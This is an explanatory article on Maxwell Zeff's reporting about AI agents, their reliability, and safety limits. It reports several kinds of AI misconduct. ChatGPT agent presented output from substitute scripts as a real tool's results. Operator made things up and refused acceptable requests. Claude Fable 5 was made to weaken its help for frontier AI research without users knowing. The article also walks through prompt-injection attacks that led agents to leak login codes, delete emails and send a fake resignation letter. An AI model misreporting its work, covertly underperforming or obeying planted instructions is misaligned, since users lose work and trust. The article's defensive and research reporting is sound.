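# Maxwell Zeff's reporting on AI agents and their reliability and safety limits

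## Who Maxwell Zeff is and what he covers

Maxwell Zeff is a technology journalist who reports on artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. He covered the subject for Gizmodo, TechCrunch and WIRED, and by October 2026 he was at The Wall Street Journal. During those years the leading AI companies began to sell agents, which are systems that click through websites, buy things or change software for a user. Zeff came to report regularly on how reliably agents do this work and what keeps them from doing damage.

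Zeff graduated from the University of Massachusetts, worked as a production assistant at MSNBC and interned at Connecticut Public Broadcasting and Bloomberg News, according to Roush (2024) in *TechCrunch hires Zeff as a senior writer*. At Bloomberg he wrote some of the first stories on the crisis at Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to start-ups and failed in March 2023. He then covered AI policy and content moderation (platforms' rules for keeping or removing users' posts) for Gizmodo. TechCrunch hired him in July 2024 to cover consumer news and AI, and he shared a credit with Bellan, Korosec and colleagues on *Equity*, the site's business podcast. He left at the end of October 2025, as Roush (2025) reported in *Zeff departs TechCrunch for new opportunity*.

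Zeff joined WIRED as a senior writer on 17 November 2025. In a staff memo that Roush (2025) published in *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter*, executive editor Brian Barrett said Zeff would cover "the business of artificial intelligence" and called him "relentless, well-sourced". Barrett was welcoming a new hire, so the memo is poor evidence of how accurate Zeff's stories are, but it is better evidence of what the job was. Barrett wanted scoops about start-ups and their leaders, and a reporter on that beat first encounters AI agents as products that companies are trying to sell.

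Zeff writes about agents fairly rarely. He announces his stories on the social network Bluesky, and only three posts in a run of 25 from January to November 2025 mention agents (Zeff, 2025). The others cover subjects such as Elon Musk's $97 billion bid for OpenAI, conversations between Meta's chatbots and teenagers, a plan by the internet company Cloudflare to make AI firms pay for scraping websites, and the last days of the gadget maker Humane.

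Because the text of Zeff's articles was not available, this account relies on his bylines, headlines and public statements, and on other people's reports of his stories. It leaves out his work at the Journal. Headlines and posts show what he chose to put first, but not the qualifications later in the articles.

### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, buying or running code, to complete a task for a user. A chatbot returns text, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop. The model receives the goal and information about the current state of the task, such as a screenshot, the text of a web page or the output of a program. It produces an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which produces the next action. The loop ends when the model signals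 that the task is complete or when something else stops it.

Gerrit De Vynck of The Washington Post used "agent" to mean AI that operates a computer roughly as a human would, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog (Willison, in *AI's next leap requires intimate access to your digital life*). Companies use the word more loosely, for almost anything that does office work. OpenAI says the agent it unveiled in September 2026 can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems (CBS News, in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

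Suppose a user wants a return flight from Boston to Chicago for under $300, leaving on Friday 12 March and coming back that Sunday. A chatbot might list some airlines and a likely price. If the price is wrong, the user finds out at the checkout and has lost a minute. An agent opens a travel site, enters the cities and dates, reads the results, chooses a fare, enters the passenger's name, responds to offers of seats, bags and insurance, fills in the card number and buys the ticket.

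Nearly every one of those actions can go wrong. The calendar may have opened on April. The $280 fare may exclude a cabin bag, which brings the price to $350. A nickname in the passenger field may not match the traveller's identity card. The page may stall after payment, and pressing the button again would then buy a second ticket. Someone may have planted instructions for the agent in the page, an attack called prompt injection; Willison told De Vynck that language models are "inherently gullible".

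These slips are worse than a chatbot's because the later steps build on them. Once the agent has chosen April, it will find a suitable April flight, and nothing on the remaining pages will look wrong. The user can close the window at no cost before payment, but afterward the mistake costs a change fee or the whole fare. Many agents therefore include a confirmation step, in which the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it, and the natural place for one is just before payment. It helps only if the user reads the summary and notices the month.

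As early as 1995, Pattie Maes, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, told WIRED that "people will question who is responsible for the actions of an agent". One of her examples was an agent that buys something its user does not want. When Rogers called her again for *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she was as optimistic about agents as ever.

### Reliability and safety limits

An agent's reliability is how often it completes a task correctly without help. An agent that books the right flight in the wrong month has failed, no matter how many steps it got right, and so has one that needs the user to take over halfway. Zeff applied a test similar to the second in February 2025, when he wrote that Operator, OpenAI's first agent for using websites, "requires too much user intervention" to count as truly autonomous, though he added that it showed where the industry was heading.

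Agents are less reliable on long tasks because each extra step is another chance to fail. If a task has *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *pⁿ*. For example, an agent that gets 98% of its clicks right would complete a 20-click booking about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
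| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

By the same formula, an agent must succeed at each step about 99.74% of the time to finish 95% of 20-step tasks, which allows roughly one error in 390 steps.

The calculation ignores that agents can correct their mistakes and that mistakes are seldom independent. An agent may notice that the calendar reads April and go back. If it corrects half of its mistakes, the effective success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, and success over 20 steps rises to 82%. If mistakes aren't independent, a 98% success rate at each step could mean anything from a 60% chance of a run without mistakes, if no two ever occur in the same run, to a 98% chance, if they all occur in the same few runs. Clustering seems more likely, because an agent that misreads one airline's calendar today will probably misread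 it tomorrow. An average of 67% may therefore combine near-perfect results on most sites with very poor ones on a few, which makes it a bad guide for someone who always flies with that airline.

In May 2025 Zeff asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) stood in the way of AI with human-level abilities. Amodei said they did not and that models already hallucinated less than people do. Even if he was right about single statements, that would not mean an agent books flights more reliably than a person, because a booking depends on a chain of steps and on whether anybody checks them before paying.

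Safety limits are separate from reliability. They stop an agent from doing things its maker or user has ruled out, such as spending above a set sum, sending email without approval, or helping with a cyberattack. A highly reliable agent with hardly any limits will carry out a harmful request very well, while an agent with strict limits may still fail at half of what it tries. A confirmation step is a safety limit, but it also counts against reliability, as defined above, whenever the user has to correct something.

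In June 2026, a dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 showed how hard it can be for a user to tell a limit from a fault. In the model's 319-page system card, a report on its tests, risks and safeguards, Anthropic disclosed that it would weaken the model's help with requests aimed at building frontier language models, and that users would not see this happen. Such requests included help with designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage in *348 posts tagged "ai-ethics"*, a page of his weblog. The methods included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

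A developer in that small group would have received worse answers and might well have blamed the model. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard disputed that the measure served safety. He objected that Anthropic kept using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, and he thought this would widen the imbalance of power that such a limit should prevent.

By 11 June Anthropic had backed down, telling Zeff in a statement for WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Flagged requests would now pass openly to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had originally hidden the limit because a hidden safeguard can be narrower and ready sooner, whereas a visible one takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses.

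### What each kind of story can establish

Zeff writes several kinds of stories about agents, and they bear on reliability and safety limits in different ways. The most common is the launch report, an account of a new product on or near the day its maker announces it. In January 2025 he interviewed the product chief of World, a digital identity venture of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, about linking agents to a person's verified identity. In May he reported from Google's developer conference on the company's plan for agents that bring the web to users in whatever medium they like. Readers can learn from such stories what a company is selling, to whom, and which safeguards it says it has built. They can't learn whether the product works, since almost all the evidence on launch day comes from the seller. A reporter can still record what the seller has left out. In April 2025 Zeff reported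 that OpenAI would not publish a system card, the main document on a model's safety limits, for GPT-4.1 because the company said it was not a frontier model.

A hands-on test provides a little evidence from outside the company. One bad run proves that a failure can happen, but a few good runs are weak evidence of reliability. An agent with a true success rate of 67% will complete three trials without a mistake about 30% of the time, and even ten clean runs out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 74%. Few reporters run the same task ten times, but some run a longer trial instead. Scientific American recounts how the journalist Evan Ratliff launched a start-up staffed entirely by AI agents, which built an app and became good at writing LinkedIn posts. A trial like that reveals behaviour that a single afternoon of testing would miss, but it still covers only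 one company and one set of agents.

Expert-led risk stories rely on people who study how systems fail. These experts can explain how a failure happens, and sometimes demonstrate it, before anyone is harmed, but they can seldom say how often the harm occurs in ordinary use. The strength of their claims also depends on what they have examined. In October 2025 Zeff reported on Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had obtained and analysed the record of one man's delusional conversations with ChatGPT. Adler's concern about the company's handling of the case was therefore based on a record that others could in principle check, which gives it more weight than a general warning from an equally qualified person. An expert's meaning can also be lost in print. After De Vynck's story appeared, Willison doubted that the sceptical tone of his closing quotation came across.

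Zeff also reports on the companies themselves, and this is the work that Barrett praised. In 2025 he broke the news that OpenAI had reorganised its Model Behavior team, and he reported the fast-growing revenues of Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of AI coding tools. This reporting can explain why a lab is in a hurry, or who inside it decides how a model should behave. But it often depends on unnamed insiders with interests of their own, and readers learn little from it about how an agent performs on a given task.

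Anthropic's on-record apology to WIRED, which Willison (2026) called a "big scoop" in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, firmly established that the hidden safeguard had existed and that the company had promised to change it. Only tests could show whether the new, visible version worked as promised. Some details were also misreported as the story spread. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, Fable 5 had been quietly passing requests to a lesser model. Anthropic explicitly ruled this out in its system card, which stated that Fable 5 itself would answer, but less well. Anthropic's remedy was to pass requests to another model.

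## The first agents that use a computer, October 2024 to July 2025

Developers used to build a special tool for each program they wanted a language model to work with. In October 2024 Anthropic released a more general method, computer use, to developers as a public beta with its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Anthropic admitted in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) that the feature was "at times cumbersome and error-prone".

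According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude looks at a screenshot, counts how many pixels across and down the cursor must move to reach a button, and issues the click. Anthropic trained it to do this on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude then adapted to other software. But because it sees only screenshots, it misses notifications that appear and vanish between them.

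On OSWorld, a test of tasks on full operating systems such as Windows and Ubuntu, Claude completed 14.9% from screenshots alone. The next-best system scored just under 8%, and people generally score 70 to 75%. Claude's score rose to 22.0% when the testers allowed it more steps, which suggests that it had failed some tasks because it ran out of steps. It had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. While Anthropic's staff were filming demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording by clicking the wrong thing, and all the footage was lost. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

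Anthropic argued that it was better to release such a feature early, while its models needed only the second level of safeguards on its own scale, than to add it first to a model that could do catastrophic harm. That argument is reasonable for catastrophic risks, but the everyday risks fell largely on developers, who had to supply the computer themselves, as Willison (2024) noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. Anthropic advised them to begin with low-risk tasks and warned them about prompt injection.

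### Operator's scores

OpenAI aimed its first such agent at consumers. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* recounts that Sam Altman had said 2025 was the year "agents will work". On 23 January, the company released Operator to American ChatGPT Pro subscribers as a research preview, an early release that the maker presents as unfinished. Operator worked in its own remote browser, unlike OpenAI's later ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that people also use themselves.

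The model behind it, Computer-Using Agent, combined GPT-4o's vision with two further stages of training. It learned to read a screen and click accurately through supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples. It learned to plan and recover from errors through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training reinforces the ones that succeed.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports the agent's scores on three tests. The agent completed 38.1% of OSWorld, against 22.0% for the best earlier system and 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which imitates shops, forums and similar sites offline, it reached 58.1%, one point above the best earlier web agent and 20 points below people. It reached 87% on WebVoyager, which uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps, though OpenAI noted that most of the tasks are relatively simple. OpenAI called all three results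 state of the art, but its table shows that an earlier, specialised web agent also reached 87% on WebVoyager. OpenAI's agent matched that score using only a screen, mouse and keyboard.

These scores may also overstate the product's performance, or at least come from an agent that behaved differently. In an OSWorld example that OpenAI published, the prompt gave the model full authority to act and told it not to ask for confirmation because the user would not be watching, whereas the Operator released to customers stopped to ask.

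OpenAI's small trials of Operator itself are more informative for a prospective user. OpenAI chose the tasks to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so the average result means little, but the results vary widely.

| Task | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Look up bear habitats and species in Britannica | 10 |
| Enter a shopping list in Todoist | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of 1990s songs | 10 |
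| Find a deal on a particular soda at Target | 9 |
| Find a London concert hall, with hints about the site's filters | 8 |
| Find the same hall without the hints | 3 |
| Format a short text in an unfamiliar editor | 4 |
| Find a Seattle townhouse that meets a detailed brief | 3 |

In the concert hall case, the better prompt gave the closing time and told Operator to look in the filters section, and successes rose from three to eight. With so few attempts, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so the effect is likely but not certain. If it is real, good results depend partly on the user already knowing the website, and a user who knows it has less need of an agent.

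### How OpenAI tried to contain Operator's mistakes

Before any safeguards were in place, OpenAI also ran the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were reversible within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two cases of labels stripped from emails in bulk, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

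In *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer*, Keegan (2025) reported this as a "consequential mistake 13% of the time". That is too harsh, because most of the 13 mistakes were easy to correct and the released product had safeguards that the tested model lacked. The figure is also not a failure rate, because a task that the agent abandoned might cause no nuisance of this kind.

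As its main safeguard, Operator was supposed to pause for the user's confirmation before it submitted an order, sent an email or did anything else with effects outside the browser. OpenAI estimated that these pauses cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator paused in 92% of the cases where it should have. For passwords and payment details, it handed the browser to the user and took no screenshots while the user typed. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

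Operator also refused some tasks altogether, including bank transactions and decisions on job applications. It refused 94% of such high-risk requests in one test and 97% of harmful requests in another. OpenAI had deliberately made Operator cautious, which also led it to refuse acceptable requests. In tests for needless refusals, it avoided them 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI trained the model to resist prompt injection and added a second model to monitor the screen for it. In 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, attacks still succeeded against the trained model 23% of the time, down from 62% without any protection. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts collected from OpenAI's testers and wrongly flagged only 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After one testing session, OpenAI raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. That quick fix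 was useful, but it had missed about a fifth of the attacks in that test until OpenAI saw examples of them.

### Zeff's review and the cost of supervision

Zeff reported the launch for TechCrunch and published his own trial of Operator in February 2025, under the headline "OpenAI's Operator agent helped me move, but I had to help it, too". His verdict was fairly generous. He found Operator of some use in moving house, a real and tedious task, but objected to how much help it needed, the same objection he made when he denied that it was truly autonomous.

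Other testers said much the same. A Bloomberg reporter found that Operator needed a "lot of adult supervision", according to Futurism. The Decoder collected accounts from early users who had it search for jobs and test web applications, but when it was asked to gather data on influencers, it looked in the wrong places and made things up. The NZ Herald called the $200-a-month subscription "pricey" and ran a tester's account of an agent that spent $55, presumably in New Zealand currency, on a dozen eggs, the kind of purchase a final confirmation is supposed to catch.

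Zvi Mowshowitz gathered more reactions in his newsletter, thezvi. Olivia Moore gave Operator a picture of a bill, and it did everything except enter the card details. A tester known as Sully saw it miss buttons by a few pixels and found the switch to manual control clumsy. Dean Ball tried and failed to book an Amtrak train with it, and Thomas Woodside asked whether anyone succeeds at that on the first try. His question was fair, since hardly any of these testers timed a person on the same task.

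The newsletter Understanding AI did make the comparison. Its reviewer asked Operator to put 16 groceries in an online basket, and it added 13, leaving out the pineapple, onions and pasta sauce. On the second try, the site logged Operator out partway through. After the reviewer logged it back in, it wrongly reported that some items were unavailable for delivery. Filling the basket took more than 30 minutes, and the reviewer had to intervene several times. The reviewer ordered the same groceries by hand in under four minutes.

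OpenAI's defenders can reply that many of the pauses were deliberate. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of Operator's standing instructions, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted. They require Operator to ask before the last step of any task with outside effects, and forbid it to ask before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a basket. A reviewer who counts every pause as a fault is therefore penalizing Operator for working as designed. An agent that never stopped would have looked more autonomous, but by OpenAI's count, in every 100 tasks it would have made about five mistakes that were hard to undo or worse.

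The reply works for passwords and checkouts, but not for the lost login, the missed buttons or the imaginary delivery problem, where the user had to step in because the agent had failed. Zeff's headline and most of the other complaints don't separate the two kinds of help. Operator paused in the wrong places for at least one user, who called it "simply too slow" in a Reddit post cited by Futurism but was also annoyed when it failed to ask for help.

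Even a well-placed pause takes the user's attention. An agent is worth using if briefing it, answering its questions and checking its work take less effort than the task itself. A half-hour grocery run would be little trouble if the user could ignore it until the end. But four minutes of shopping leaves very little room for interventions, and watch mode prevents the user from walking away from an email task. TweakTown's *AI Agents like OpenAI's 'Operator' have a long way to go* quotes a tester who said the follow-up questions "negated any time saved".

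Mowshowitz thought checking a basket took little effort and that people would check less carefully over time. After five correct orders they would glance at the sixth, and by the eleventh or twentieth they would not look. One of his readers answered that checking is often worse than shopping, because the shopper has to make all at once the decisions that are usually spread over the whole session. Both views are plausible, and together they cast doubt on the confirmation step, which is tiresome while people take it seriously and may no longer catch errors by the time it becomes easy. At 13 errors in 100 tasks, a conscientious user would find nothing wrong 87 times.

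Opinions differed on how soon better models would ease the problem. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had early access, expected many people to use an updated version for ordinary tasks within a year, while the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spoke of a decade of agents. Raw ability improved quickly. According to Gaugr, a software company's blog, Claude later scored 72.5% on OSWorld, about the human level. But in its documentation for computer use, Anthropic still advises developers to have a person confirm financial transactions and other steps with real consequences.

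### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into a broader product, ChatGPT agent. It combined Operator's browser with deep research, a tool that reads many sources and writes a report. It also had a terminal for running code and could connect to a user's accounts on services such as Google Drive. Understanding AI reported that OpenAI's Casey Chu explained the merger by saying that Operator was slow with long articles because it had to scroll, and that deep research was poor at interactive pages.

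OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that giving the agent more tools meant a successful prompt injection could do more harm. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, restricted what the terminal could fetch and kept watch mode. The agent's model was not safer than its predecessors in every respect. OpenAI had already replaced Operator's original model with one built on its reasoning model, o3, and that version did better than ChatGPT agent on four of five tests.

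| Share of cases handled correctly | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring stray instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Protecting data the agent would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asking for confirmation when needed | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

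The results for stray instructions and data protection are for the model without its monitors, and OpenAI considered the confirmation figure an underestimate. In testing, ChatGPT agent always asked for confirmation before a financial transaction. But the agent, which could read a user's files, failed to protect data in a third of the hardest cases, so protection in those cases depended on the monitors.

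### The biological rating

Most of the public argument concerned biological risk instead. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI classed as "High" for this risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It chose the rating as a precaution, because its previous models were already close to the threshold and a series of small improvements could push a model past it.

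Six months earlier, OpenAI had rated Operator "Low". Operator's model completed 1% of a set of biological tasks, partly because it misread long strings of DNA letters on the screen. ChatGPT agent belonged to the stronger o3 family and could read text directly.

The evidence on the agent's abilities was mixed. Staff of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version without safety training and found it roughly level with o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. It answered four of ten very hard questions of that sort correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. When the agent could not install a piece of biological design software, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's results. Seven other experts found that its knowledge approached a specialist's but that it was weaker at carrying out tasks, and that some of its wrong details could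 set a semi-experienced user back by months. Poor reliability was therefore a barrier to misuse for the time being, but developers can't count on it because improving the agent for ordinary users also weakens that barrier.

OpenAI deliberately layered its safeguards. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, and passed those to a second model that judged whether an answer was safe to show. It also banned users who kept trying. On difficult prompts from expert testers, the first model alone responded safely 88% of the time. On a separate set of hard cases, the second model caught 84% of dangerous content. If the two failed independently, about 2% of such attempts would get through, but they may not, since a clever prompt could defeat both.

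OpenAI had several groups attack the system before release:

- Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI patched these or decided on review that the content was allowed.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks, meaning methods that work across many requests. It had privileged access to the monitors' reasoning, which made the search easier than it would be for an outsider. OpenAI patched all seven.
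- FAR.AI, a safety research group, spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the reliance on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use could be a single point of failure, but judged ChatGPT agent more resistant than comparable models.

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, helped novices. People with scientific training outside biology took hour-long quizzes on two biological agents, with and without the product. With it, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and the results are good evidence against one that big, but they don't rule out a smaller benefit on the first quiz. The study also fits poorly with OpenAI's account of the threat. OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or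 months of persistent questioning, yet it cited these one-hour quizzes as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous information over many sessions.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for publishing so much, inviting outside testers and acting without waiting for proof, though it still had questions about whether the framework would prevent misuse. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it claimed to meet its own "High" standard for security, and called the standard so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim. Security matters because a thief who obtained a version of the model without safety training would face none of the refusals or monitors. The post also noted that OpenAI had said nothing about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues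 aims its makers did not intend.

These judgements are compatible. The unusually detailed tests that OpenAI disclosed support the claim that ChatGPT agent was hard for anyone without special access to misuse at launch. But the company set the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and decided when the remaining risk was small enough. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) cites the newsletter Transformer's conclusion that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

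OpenAI gave its next major model, GPT-5 thinking, the same precautionary rating. Outside testers have since found that later safeguards vary in strength. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe biology prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best performers on the same test refused more than 90%.

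## Browser agents and the warnings of security experts, from August 2025

Unlike Operator, the next products put the agent in the browser on the user's own computer, where the user is often already logged in to email, bank and work accounts. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser in July 2025. Anthropic began testing an extension for Google's Chrome in August, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October.

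### How prompt injection works

Planted instructions can fool an agent because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to prioritize the user's request, but the model learns only a strong tendency to do so. TidBITS's *Be Cautious with Agentic Web Browsers* (2025) explains that "all text is tokens" to a language model, which therefore can't reliably spot a malicious instruction inside a legitimate page.

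Telling the agent to ignore every instruction it reads would not solve the problem, because an agent that handles email has to act on some emailed requests, such as a colleague asking to move a meeting to Thursday. It must judge which requests the user would want it to follow, and a competent attacker writes a malicious request that looks like one of them.

The damage depends on what the agent can reach, and in a logged-in browser it can read and send email and spend money. Ordinary browsers restrict malicious websites with the same-origin policy, a rule from 1995 that stops one site from reading or changing another's content, so a user can keep a dubious page open beside a bank account reasonably safely. A browser agent can undo that protection because it acts with the user's access to both sites and can carry information from one to the other.

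### Brave's research and Anthropic's figures

*Agentic Browser Security* demonstrated the problem in Comet in August 2025. Chaikin and Sahib, who wrote it, work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. They asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page that contained a malicious comment. Without further input from the user, Comet obeyed the comment and gave away the user's email address and a one-time login code from their Gmail. These were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

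Brave told Perplexity about the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity issued a fix two days later, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared fixed, but after publishing its findings on 20 August, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

On 21 October, the day Atlas came out, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described a similar weakness in Comet's screenshot feature and another in the Fellou browser. They called prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category". Brave was building its own browser agent, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, and a few small browsers are weak evidence about a whole category. But the cause Chaikin and Sahib identified, a failure to separate the user's words from the page's, could affect any browser agent.

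Anthropic had by then published figures for its own product in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which reports 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the security team told Claude to delete the user's emails, and Claude deleted them without asking.

Anthropic then revised Claude's standing instructions, blocked financial and other high-risk sites, and began testing classifiers to detect suspicious instructions. The attack success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, it fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers and advised them to keep Claude away from financial, legal and medical sites.

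Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". That is harsh as a description of the risk in an ordinary session, since the figure applies only when someone attacks. Anthropic also ran the tests in an autonomous mode that omitted most of the usual requests for approval. But attackers can try repeatedly. If ten independent attempts each had an 11.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time. An attacker could also send the same email to thousands of people and need only a few of their agents to obey.

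### The launch of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released its Atlas browser for Mac. Paying customers got an agent mode that could click and type on websites. OpenAI invited new users to import their bookmarks, browsing history and saved passwords. Willison's main complaint in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) was how little the launch post said about prompt injection.

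Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on social media the next day that OpenAI wanted people to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, but that prompt injection remained "a frontier, unsolved security problem". OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, added systems to detect attacks and prepared to block new ones quickly. Users could choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent had no access to their accounts. Stuckey recommended it whenever a task didn't need an account, and suggested keeping logged-in use to narrow tasks on trusted sites. On sensitive sites, Atlas was supposed to pause if the user left the tab, as in Operator's watch mode.

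Willison liked the logged-out mode because it limits the damage even when an attack succeeds. He was less impressed by defences that depend on recognising attacks, because a determined attacker will look for one they miss. He also thought it unfair to leave the choice of mode to ordinary users. When he tried watch mode on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and on a banking site, it failed on both, and Atlas kept working after he switched to another application. One informal trial can't show how often watch mode failed, but banking sites are the most obvious place where it should work.

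### Zeff's October story

Zeff reported the launch of Atlas for TechCrunch, and later in October he published "The glaring security risks with AI browser agents". The fullest independent account of that story is This Week in Security's *AI browsers are a hot mess of security risks*, a newsletter post by Zack Whittaker, who called Zeff's story "excellent reporting". Whittaker disclosed that he had also worked at TechCrunch, so his praise is weak evidence of the story's quality, and the passages he quoted are more useful.

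Cybersecurity experts told TechCrunch that browser agents threaten users' privacy more than traditional browsers do. They advised people to consider how much access to give an agent and whether the benefits justify it. Zeff wrote that, without sufficient safeguards, an attack could expose emails or logins, or make the agent buy or post things the user had not intended. He added that there was no clear way to prevent such attacks entirely.

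Whittaker doesn't name the experts, so readers can't judge their authority from his account. He quotes Stuckey's admission and Brave's phrase "systemic challenge" without saying whether either came from Zeff's story. He also doesn't say whether Zeff included a reply from the labs. Leaving one out would matter little for the central claim, which Stuckey had already conceded in public, but it would matter more for the safeguards, because readers who didn't know about logged-out mode would miss the simplest way to reduce the risk. When Fortune asked OpenAI for comment that week, the company referred it to Stuckey's post.

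"Glaring" is a fair word for the weakness. Brave had demonstrated it repeatedly, Anthropic had measured it, and OpenAI admitted it had no solution. The evidence of harm to ordinary users was much weaker. Snow observed in *AI web browsers are here. They're not safe* that the attacks demonstrated so far had been fairly limited, reaching such things as email addresses, verification codes and browser settings. TidBITS thought the browsers had too few users to attract sophisticated criminals and worked too poorly to exploit reliably. The passages Whittaker quoted are more careful than the headline, since they describe what attacks *can* do and leave the decision to the reader.

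Whittaker concluded that the benefits "just aren't worth it". Snow reported that in December the research firm Gartner advised its corporate clients to block AI browsers.

The headline also covers products that differed considerably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, contrasts ChatGPT agent, which asked for approval before sensitive operations, with Comet, which ran on its own once started. The index found no published safety evaluation of Comet's agent and no testing by outsiders. For a customer choosing between the two, these differences mattered more than a general warning that browser agents were risky.

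### OpenAI trains an attacker

Two months later, OpenAI supported the most pessimistic part of Zeff's story. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people.

The same post describes how OpenAI tries to reduce the risk. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack Atlas. The model proposes a malicious text, and a simulator runs the browser agent against it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model can then revise the text and try again several times before settling on a final version. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's model has an advantage in finding weaknesses first. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked.

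In one simulated case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent found a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained agent, but the post gives no success rates from before or after the change, so readers can't tell how much safer it was. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts considered the risks "a feature not a bug".

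OpenAI gave users much the same advice as the experts in Zeff's story. It told them to limit the agent's access to logged-in accounts, give it specific tasks and check its confirmation requests carefully.

### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran a broader test, described in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). They assumed that some prompt injections would succeed and examined what an attacker could then reach. They built test websites on separate domains, some with a page from one site embedded in a page from another, and asked the agents in seven browsers to read the pages and act on them.

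| Browser | Reads a page embedded from another site | Types into a page on request | Reads a password shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (agent mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
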